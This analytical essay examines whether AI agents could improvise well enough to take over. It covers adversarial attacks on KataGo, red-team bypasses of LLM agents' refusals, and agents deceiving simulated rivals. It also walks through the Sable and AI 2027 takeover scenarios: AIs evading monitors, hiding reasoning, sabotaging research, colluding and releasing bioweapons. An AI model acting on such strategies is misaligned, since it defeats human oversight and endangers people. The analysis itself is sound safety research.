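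Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the one KataGo's developers had chosen, with more examples of the trick added over time. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's kind was the cause of the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

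| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples (December 2023) | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added examples (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
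| Different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table were all rings that differed in size, location, or the stones inside them. A person who understands one of these rings can handle them all, but the networks seem to have learned each kind separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

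The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Blocking a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the training against them. But each repair protected KataGo against little more than the attacks it had already faced, so the next attacker needed to find only one it hadn't faced. The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish how well today's version would resist attack.

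### Novelty by chance and novelty by choice

Most unfamiliar situations arise without anyone intending them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Nobody was trying to trick Mona, and the staff corrected the mistake. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

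An opponent can make a rare weakness cause failures far more often than chance would. Suppose an agent mishandles one situation in 10,000 and meets 100 situations a day. By chance, it will fail about once every 100 days. Now suppose an opponent can try 1,000 situations a day on a copy of the agent. Even if the opponent picks them at random, it will find a failure after about ten days on average, and from then on it can cause that failure whenever it likes. If the developer halves the number of weak spots, chance failures fall to one every 200 days and the opponent's search takes twenty days, but the attack it finds works just as well. In terms of Ashby's law, the opponent is searching for a disturbance to which the regulator has no adequate response.

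This is why KataGo's average strength was such a poor guide to its safety against an adversary. The attack also depended on the opponent being able to make many attempts with little effort, steer the real system into the weakness it had found, and count on the system not changing in the meantime. These conditions held for KataGo but do not always hold. An agent built on an LLM might not meet the last one, since it can reason about a strange request, write down what happened and behave differently next time.

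### Agents with email, memory and twenty opponents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested such agents in February 2026. The team set up six, each with its own virtual computer and files that served as long-term memory. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands on their computers, and edit their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers had two weeks to break them and found at least ten significant security breaches.

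Rewording a request was often enough to get around an agent's refusal. One agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal the social security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email instead, it supplied the number along with bank details and medical information. Another, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger complained of a technical fault, blamed Ash for it and said time was running out. Ash then handed over the full text of nine emails unrelated to the stranger. The agents refused some requests, such as one for their configuration files, but they tended to refuse only what looked suspicious, so an attacker just had to make the request look harmless.

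The researchers also tried to trap the agents in endless activity, changing their approach after each attempt. They first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. Next they gave Ash a task in which every check of a file altered that file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the job was done. In a later attempt, they told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep answering each other. The agents did so for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves.

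When someone asked Ash what would happen if it ran many such background programs, it correctly predicted that they would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the existing ones running. Ash could explain the danger but didn't apply the explanation to what it was doing, whereas KataGo's network had no adequate grasp of rings. Ash's kind of weakness should be easier to fix, because a harness can make an agent check its work before it acts.

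The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how common they are. They also let strangers talk to the agents, which goes against the security advice for OpenClaw, the harness they used. The models date from before the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The same approaches might not work on today's best models, but twenty determined people might still find others that do.

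### Shopkeepers and their customers

A longer trial allows some comparison between older and newer models. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs to have an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods such as tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, it ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic also gave it customer records, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for its stock, and told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

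Claudius became much better at honest business and rarely lost money over a week. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among its most effective changes, which fits the idea that procedures can make up for some failures of judgement. But the models, tools and instructions changed together, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

Anthropic added a second agent, a "CEO", to impose discipline on Claudius, and this repair moved a weakness elsewhere. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the entire sale. The CEO ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, much as KataGo shared blind spots with the copies of itself it trained against.

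Customers could still cause trouble deliberately. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted to name the CEO "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. After a further suggestion, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in. Another time, both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a rogue agent with different training might be harder to persuade, and results from shops would exaggerate how easily it could be manipulated.

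Newer models differ widely in how they handle a fixed scam. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did. Opus did better than Claudius did with dubious offers. However, retrained KataGo also did well against the original adversary, before anyone trained a new one. To find out whether Opus resists fraud in general, someone would have to let the fraudster study its refusals and try again.

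### When the AI does the searching

So far the AI has been the defender, but responders might not be very good at attacking. They can be slow, they may disagree with one another, and they often follow published procedures. The AI might then be the side that looks for weaknesses.

The KataGo case partly supports this view, because the adversary was also an AI. Many players had studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these flaws. The adversary found them by practicing against a frozen copy of KataGo, not by improvising well, since it couldn't even beat amateurs. An AI system that planned to evade responders could do the same with any of their software that it could copy, such as a malware scanner or an automated identity check. It would work out how to evade the software over weeks beforehand, failing as often as it needed to, and would face little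 that was new during the actual attempt.

An AI system cannot practise on a frozen copy of a police force. It would need a substitute, such as an LLM playing an investigator, and an attack that works on the substitute may work far less often on the real target. The adversary that almost always beat KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Pelrine, who understood why the trick worked, beat Leela Zero even when it examined 100,000 positions per move. Practising on a substitute is therefore much more useful to a system that can also work out what to change when the real opponent reacts differently.

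Andon Labs has some evidence that AI agents look for advantages over others without being prompted. Futurism reports that in the company's simulated vending business, Claude steered competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they were desperate. According to Vending Times (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in a July 2026 contest, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 still finished behind Sol, with about $7,000 compared with about $7,400. Such behaviour does not decline steadily with newer models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as an improvement in this respect and Fable 5 as a step back. But the rivals in these contests were other AI agents in a simulation, and they could not investigate a cheat or turn it off.

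Real people tire and make mistakes. Anthropic's employees gradually lost interest in tricking Claudius, and the company had to bring in reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to keep up the pressure. In the *Agents of Chaos* laboratory, an owner panicked over what looked like an endless conversation between two agents and took Flux offline, although a user had been prompting them to continue. The shutdown still worked, because people who control the computer an agent runs on can stop it even when they are wrong about what it is doing.

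If an agent escapes to computers that responders don't control, they need another way to stop it. They may still have a copy of its model, since the developer has one and anyone can download an open-weight model. They could then search for inputs that make the agent reveal its location or stop working, just as Wang and colleagues searched for positions that defeated KataGo. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics card of a 2017 type, or a little over two days on 1,000 of them. Running thousands of copies would protect an agent against the seizure of one server, but not against such an attack if all the copies shared the weakness.

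Responders who knew the weaknesses of an agent in hiding would have trouble getting it to read anything that exploited them. A Go program has to respond to every move, and Claudius had to talk to its customers, but a hidden agent can ignore messages from strangers. Responders would have to reach it through channels it can't avoid, such as the companies that rent it computers or the web pages it reads. The fewer of these it needs, the harder its weaknesses would be to exploit. The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 gives some idea of what agents can do against real defences.

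## Sable: a takeover by an AI that escapes and works in secret

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI system that escapes from its developer and secretly takes over the world. Sable has to complete a long series of steps without people ever discovering what it is doing, whereas KataGo could start another game after a loss and Claudius could reopen the morning after losing money.

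### The story in six stages

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the plot. A company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 graphics processors. Sable has a lasting memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and becomes more capable the more processors it runs on. During the night, its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's monitoring software no longer detects the warning signs. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants outside Galvanic's control and forms a plan. It has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work, so it shapes that work to pass the plan on to later copies. It also withholds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof would attract attention.

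Sable escapes after Galvanic sells it to large companies. Copies on the customers' networks begin to coordinate, steal the model's weights, and start an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors to direct the rest. Sable then secretly replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public. It spends two months using that model to gather money and helpers. Some copies work as remote freelancers, some befriend isolated people, and others run scams or influence lobbyists.

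Sable stays hidden and, after another three months, sabotages rival AI projects. It can't reach some military laboratories, so it decides to weaken humanity as a whole. It starts a pandemic that people can fight only with treatments designed by copies of Sable. Within six months, a tenth of the world's population has died, every available processor is running Sable, and resistance to automation has ended. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself smarter without changing its aims. It becomes superintelligent and invents new ways of making things. It comes to dominate the planet and no longer needs people, who die.

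The six stages differ greatly in what they require of the AI. In the grades below, "high" means that a feature makes the stage harder. The grades assume competent responders.

| Stage | Unfamiliarity | Opposition | Time to respond | Chance to retry | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the plan | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Getting out | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
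| Gathering money and helpers | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Staying hidden, hampering rivals | Medium | High | Medium | High | High |
| Weakening humanity | High | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Dominating | High | Low | Low | Low | High |

### Routine work and improvised work

Gathering money and helpers needs the least improvisation. People have written a lot about programming, freelancing and winning someone's trust, so an LLM has had plenty of material to learn from. A single failure also does little damage. If a client turns down one copy, another applies elsewhere, and if a lonely person stops replying, Sable loses only the time it spent talking to them. Andon Labs' café shows that an AI agent can still fail to make a profit, but Sable runs many copies and needs only some of them to succeed.

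The escape also relies mostly on practised skills, because it is largely computer work. A copy can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and the book gives Sable several possible routes. Escaping becomes harder if each failed attempt leaves traces that somebody reads.

Forming the plan is much less routine. No earlier model has left Sable a method for influencing its own training, and it can't test one without risking discovery. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that Sable produces over a trillion strings of numbers that night, which would take a person fourteen thousand years to think if each were worth one English word. Sable thinks so fast that it rarely has to act before it has thought, but it can't work out how an unfamiliar monitor will react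 by thinking alone.

Staying hidden requires the most improvisation. Suppose a bank employee notices an odd payment. The employee might freeze the account, call the police, or say nothing and watch where the money goes next. Sable has to respond without knowing how much the employee knows, and a clumsy cover-up could reveal more than the payment did. A rival laboratory that discovers sabotage creates a similar problem, because it may quietly change its defences.

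Sable hardly ever faces such a moment in the book. Its two notable setbacks are that it can't yet improve itself safely and can't reach the military laboratories, and it has months to find a way around each. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers, and that nobody suspects an autonomous AI of causing the plague. Sable therefore gets through the stage that should most test its ability to improvise largely because the people who should respond to it don't.

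The pandemic is a mixed case. Sable can't test it first or undo it, and nobody could predict how several billion frightened people would behave. But Sable has arranged for those people to turn to it for help, so they do much of the adapting themselves when they reorganise medicine and industry around it. In the last stage, domination, the science is entirely new, but Sable can repeat failed experiments and nobody can interfere. This stage is therefore the most like the mathematical problems that AI systems have recently solved, except that the experiments are physical. Kraus doubts that even a superintelligence could quickly invent the microscopic self-copying factories that Sable uses to complete its takeover.

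### Only one attempt

An AI system can't rehearse a full takeover, because a realistic rehearsal would itself be an attack on the world. It can practise many of the parts, but it will carry them out together for the first time in the real attempt. If it fails early and people realise what it was trying to do, they may shut it down, search for its copies and put every similar system under guard.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* discusses projects of this kind, though its subject is humanity's attempt to control superintelligence. It uses the example of the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The engineers understood the physics and had experience of earlier probes, but they couldn't reproduce on Earth what eleven months in space would do to the fuel lines. Yudkowsky also warns against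 assuming that a project allows many tries because its parts do. A country can lose a battle and fight another, but if it loses the war it may not get a second one. Sable is in the same position, and the environment it can't fully reproduce in a test is human society.

The difficulty grows with the number of steps. If a takeover needs twelve unrehearsed steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the probability that all twelve succeed is 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the takeover would fail almost half the time. At 99% per step, the probability of success rises to 0.99¹² = 0.89. To reach 95% overall, the system would need about 99.6% at every step.

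Retries make success much more likely. If the system can repeat each step once without harm, a step fails only when both attempts do, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. All twelve steps then succeed with probability 0.9975¹² = 0.97. One harmless retry per step therefore helps more than raising each step's reliability from 95% to 99%. But if half of the failures alert somebody, or come from a misunderstanding that would also ruin the second attempt, the probability that all twelve succeed falls to 0.73.

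These calculations treat the steps as independent, meaning that success or failure at one doesn't change the odds at the next. They probably aren't independent, and the error can go either way. Steps that draw on the same ability tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance of completing them all. If Sable is equally likely to be a very good schemer, with 99% reliability at each step, or a mediocre one, with 91%, the average is still 95%, but the chance of completing all twelve steps is 60%, the average of 89% and 32%. Growing suspicion lowers the chance. If reliability starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point with each step as traces accumulate, the chance of completing all twelve is 26%.

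A careful system could improve its odds, at a price:

- **Simulation.** If practice raises eight of the twelve steps to 99% and leaves four at 95%, the total rises from 54% to 75%. The four would probably be those that involve suspicious people, for whom Sable has only substitutes to practise on. The Go adversary's poor results against programs it hadn't trained against show how much can be lost in the transfer.
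- **Fallback plans.** Three different routes that each work 60% of the time give a 94% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.4³), provided that a failure on one doesn't expose or block the others. Yudkowsky's essay has an example of a fallback that failed. Engineers could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars by sending it new software, until an update in 1982 accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, and they could send it nothing more.
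- **Caution.** A system can wait until it is better prepared. But as *Can the AI afford to wait* argues, waiting has its own risks for an AI with hidden aims, which may therefore try to seize power sooner. Suppose that Sable needs two years to get from 95% to 99% per step, and that in each month its developer has a 3% chance of discovering or retraining it. It has a 48% chance of lasting that long, which brings its overall chance down to 43%, worse than the 54% it started with. At a monthly risk of 1%, waiting would pay, with an overall chance of 70%.

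An AI under this pressure might act before it is ready. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, whose author has a background in national security, argues that this is quite likely, because people of roughly equal intelligence often strike too early and overestimate their chances. An early attempt would be good news if it led people to prevent the next one.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent the next one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that people have mostly shown little concern when AI models tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that even the COVID pandemic did not lead governments to stop the riskiest research on viruses. If they are right, later systems could still attempt a takeover after one fails. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would give about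 a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Kraus replies that it would take a separate book to assess their general claim that humanity responds poorly to shocks. The response would depend heavily on what the system had tried to do, since a foiled theft of weights is easier to ignore than a foiled attack on a country.

### Would a far more capable mind find it easy?

Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the percentages. They write that an AI capable of killing everyone is not the sort that "makes clumsy mistakes", and that people tend to see obstacles where a far more capable mind would see none. They compare the conflict to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army, and to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which a human player can safely predict will win even without being able to predict its moves.

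For the same reason, they present only the ending of their story as a forecast. The techniques, the company's precautions and Sable's choices are illustrations, and refuting any one of them would not refute the argument. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events and wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped from the first night to superintelligence.

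A jump like that would shorten the chain, which would raise the overall chance of success even if no step became more reliable. Three steps that each have a 95% chance of success have an 86% chance of all succeeding. But the jump would also concentrate most of the novelty in a single step, self-improvement, which takes Sable three years to master in the published version.

The comparison with Stockfish is weaker than it looks. Chess has fixed rules, so a program can simulate it exactly and practise it without limit, but Sable can't do either with a takeover. Even a superhuman player can have a weakness that others can exploit. The Go program KataGo lost to an amateur who knew its weakness. If Galvanic suspected anything, it could search its own copy of Sable for a similar weakness, so secrecy protects Sable from that search as well as from being shut down.

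An AI that was much better than people at everything, including unfamiliar things, might well do what Sable does. But the story can't refute the claim that weak fluid intelligence rules out a loss of control, because Sable's fluid intelligence is superb. A weaker system could do only part of what Sable does, such as getting money and helpers, and perhaps escaping. It might then survive as a self-copying agent that people can't remove, without coming close to ruling them.

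### What the reviewers dispute

Several reviewers object that the story simply assumes Sable has the ability its takeover requires. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* calls parallel scaling, the technique that makes Sable more capable on more processors, a "deus ex machina". Alexander knows of no existing technique like it and thinks it was added so that one AI could become dangerous overnight. Without it, many competing systems would improve over several years, and people would have time to catch some of them misbehaving.

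AI in Context's video leaves out parallel scaling. Its Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, like a larger version of current LLMs, and the takeover still succeeds. This suggests that the plot doesn't need parallel scaling. But the changes make it harder for Sable to stay hidden, because overseers can read its reasoning and somebody might intercept the messages its copies have to send one another. Staying hidden was already the stage that needed the most improvisation.

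Collier's *More Was Possible* extends the objection to the book's whole argument. Collier argues that people get only one chance to control superintelligence if AI leaps so far ahead that studying earlier systems teaches them nothing, but many chances if it improves continuously. Yet the book introduces a rapid leap in two sentences and never defends it. Yudkowsky has replied that the argument doesn't depend on such a leap.

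The supplement expands on that reply in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that some threshold separates today's AI from superintelligence, as one seems to separate chimpanzees from humans. They compare this threshold to the one in a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones and explodes if it produces 1.02. They say that if there is no such threshold, several AI systems could carry out the same plan together.

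But a conspiracy of different systems would need even more improvisation. Each would have to judge whether the others could be trusted, and any of them could reveal the plan to people in return for better treatment. The semi-outsider review questions whether even copies of one model would cooperate automatically, since identical twins don't. Sable's copies cooperate because Sable prepared them during training, which makes its first night even more important.

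That review also asks why there is no middle ground between an AI too weak to threaten humanity and one certain to win. Much stronger armies have lost wars through bad luck, and clever schemes often fail when people behave unexpectedly. In the twelve-step arithmetic, a system with a 54% chance of success falls in this middle ground. It is terrifying, but its opponents have nearly even odds. Yudkowsky and Soares's story begins with a system already past this stage, and they give little reason to think that real systems will pass through it quickly or hold off on acting until they have.

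Other critics focus on how people might respond. Kraus accepts that an AI might clear every obstacle but calls this "far from guaranteed", and treats each obstacle as a place where people could stop it. Galvanic could take the change in Sable's thinking as a warning, guard the weights better, or have cheaper AI systems read its memories and messages. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris agrees that superintelligence would probably be fatal if somebody built it in today's world with current techniques. But he expects powerful AI to be in use for some time before superintelligence arrives, so researchers will have seen many systems misbehave and learned from it. The book barely explains why those years would make no difference.

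Events have partly supported this criticism. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a world with no meaningful AI regulation. By the time Levent Alpöge and Claude actually proved it, in November 2026, California already required developers to report critical safety incidents, and researchers had spent years testing models for deception. Responders might still miss a real Sable, but they would know what to look for, and it would have to improvise more than it does in the book.

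Alexander makes a different objection, that an AI might not need Sable's hacking, blackmail and secret servers. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005 who thought people would never be foolish enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet or factories. Companies now compete to give AIs both. Alexander finds it more plausible that people will hand an AI control of the economy because it makes business sense, as they do in *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on.

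## AI 2027: a takeover by AI systems that people already trust

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, humans go extinct, as they do in the story of Sable, but here the AI never has to escape. People give it computers, factories and weapons because it is useful and because they fear that another country's AI will get ahead.

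### How the race ending unfolds

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027, its Agent-3 writes code better than any human. In September, Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could penalise dishonesty only where someone could check. Agent-4 therefore develops the goals of doing research and gaining influence, and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance.

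OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging its work and asks the company to stop using it. A committee of managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 advises members of Congress and generals, and by mid-2028 it is transforming the economy. It also secretly makes a deal with DeepCent's AI. Each system tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments let AI run the arms race. In 2029, a sham peace deal replaces the two systems with a single one, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of both. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

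These grades follow the same rules as Sable's.

| Stage | Unfamiliarity | Opposition | Time to respond | Chance to retry | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Shaping the successor | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Passing an investigation | Medium | High | Medium | High | High |
| Gaining access to power | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
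| Bargaining with a rival AI | High | High | Low | High | High |
| Turning on people | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High |

### New science, with room for mistakes

Most of the novelty in the story is scientific. Nobody knows how to build Agent-4, or how to rewrite a neural network as readable code, which is how Agent-4 produces Agent-5. But OpenBrain wants this research to succeed, a failed experiment wastes only computing time, and the result usually shows whether an idea worked. Agent-4 can test methods on tiny networks, keep the ones that still work on larger networks, and only then apply them to itself.

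Computing power limits the speed of the research more than ingenuity does. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers working at normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only about 50 times faster, because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

It is harder to check that Agent-5 is loyal than that it is clever. Agent-4 faces the same problem as OpenBrain did, since a successor smart enough to be useful might also be smart enough to fake its loyalty. AI 2027 calls this a difficult technical problem and simply states that Agent-4 can solve it. The scenario makes the task easier by having Agent-4 give Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leave the details for later. But this is still the least convincing piece of research in the story, because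 a failure could look like a success until Agent-5 was in charge.

### Trust as a substitute for improvisation

Sable has to steal its computers and hide what it does with them, whereas Agent-5's owners provide everything it needs. People who trust an AI system give it time, excuse its mistakes and reorganise their work around it, and they don't search it for weaknesses. In AI 2027, governments set up special economic zones where they waive the usual rules, and workers build factories there to Agent-5's instructions. Agent-5 therefore doesn't have to find a way around planning law or a labour shortage.

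Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the early steps, because lobbying is a familiar skill and Agent-5 is asking for things that its listeners already want to grant. It is less plausible for the following two years, when journalists, opposition politicians and foreign intelligence services would have reasons to look for a flaw. But unlike a lobbyist, Agent-5 largely controls what evidence its overseers see.

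Trust also makes waiting more useful to an AI. Sable risks discovery every month it delays. Agent-5 runs that risk too at first, but people trust it more with each week that passes without incident, and by the end of 2027 humans have little chance of taking back control. Consensus-1 then waits until its robots could defeat any resistance. If its plague failed, it could try another or send drones, so it isn't limited to one attempt.

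All this depends on fear of a rival. DeepCent's progress decides the committee's vote and leads the president to reject a Chinese offer of a pause and generals to accept weapons that no human controls. If the two countries trusted each other more than they trusted their AI systems, Agent-5 would have to gain much of its power another way.

### When investigators become suspicious

The safety team catches Agent-4 through two kinds of evidence. Adding random noise to a network normally makes it perform worse, but it makes Agent-4 better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do that research badly. Probes, detectors trained to recognise patterns in a network's internal activity, also show that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. Since probes raise false alarms and noise can have odd effects, neither finding is conclusive.

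Agent-4 stays in use because the committee votes to keep it, not because it responds cleverly. If two of the six members in the majority had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using it. AI 2027 also has a "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same meeting and leaves people in control. So even in AI 2027, ambiguous evidence could have been enough to prevent the takeover.

More determined investigators would force Agent-4 to improvise. They could give a copy a tempting chance to misbehave, erase its memory, change one detail and repeat the test. Each copy would have to keep its answers consistent with other copies' answers without knowing what those were. The investigators could retry as often as they liked, as KataGo's adversary did, and a single revealing answer could ruin Agent-4's plan.

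OpenBrain's investigators also can't read the reasoning of Agent-3 and Agent-4, which consists of long lists of numbers called "neuralese". Real investigators might not have this problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

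### Making a deal with a rival AI

DeepCent's AI realises in early 2028 that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in Agent-5's place. The two have different aims but agree to help each other against people. The story doesn't explain how they negotiate without either government noticing, or why each believes the other's promises. Either AI could betray the plan, as in a conspiracy of several Sables, so this stage needs at least as much improvisation as the investigation.

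The later peace deal is easier to enforce because the two systems jointly design a successor that gradually replaces them both. If one side breaks the agreement when the successor already runs on 30% of each side's computers, that side has to fight all of its opponent's forces as well as that 30% of its own computers. Governments send inspectors to make sure that the replacement takes place, so people unknowingly enforce a bargain between two AI systems. This safeguard doesn't exist in 2028, when the systems can rely only on each other's promises.

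Bargaining would be even harder with more rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, begins with a four-way race. Four systems have to maintain six relationships of trust, compared with one for two systems.

### What the authors have revised

The authors have mostly revised their dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview, Lifland said that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. When they published it, they still considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. In July 2025, they moved their median for a superhuman coder another year and a half later.

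In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

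The largest change came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. In the story, one appears in August 2027. The team also estimates that AI already speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which happens five months later in the story. This estimate is consistent with the slower pace they found earlier, because it is a single measure and the earlier figure was an average over many.

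Some details have turned out differently. In the story's early 2026, the best AI is bad at video games it hasn't played before, but GPT-6 Astra had mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3 by September. China starts merging its AI companies into one national project in the story's mid-2026, but in August the forecasters saw no sign of this. The story's public learns of the danger from a leaked memo, and OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to slow down.

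### How much AI research AI already does

The November revision relies mainly on a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, 80% of that acceleration, calculated multiplicatively, is a speedup of 2^0.8 = 1.74, close to the forecasters' 1.7.

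That figure depends on which developers' models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the same calculation then gives 1.3. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

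Anthropic's statements were close to METR's estimate. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

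Earlier evidence was mixed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. In a simple economic model where code and other work contribute equally to research, an eightfold increase in code alone multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

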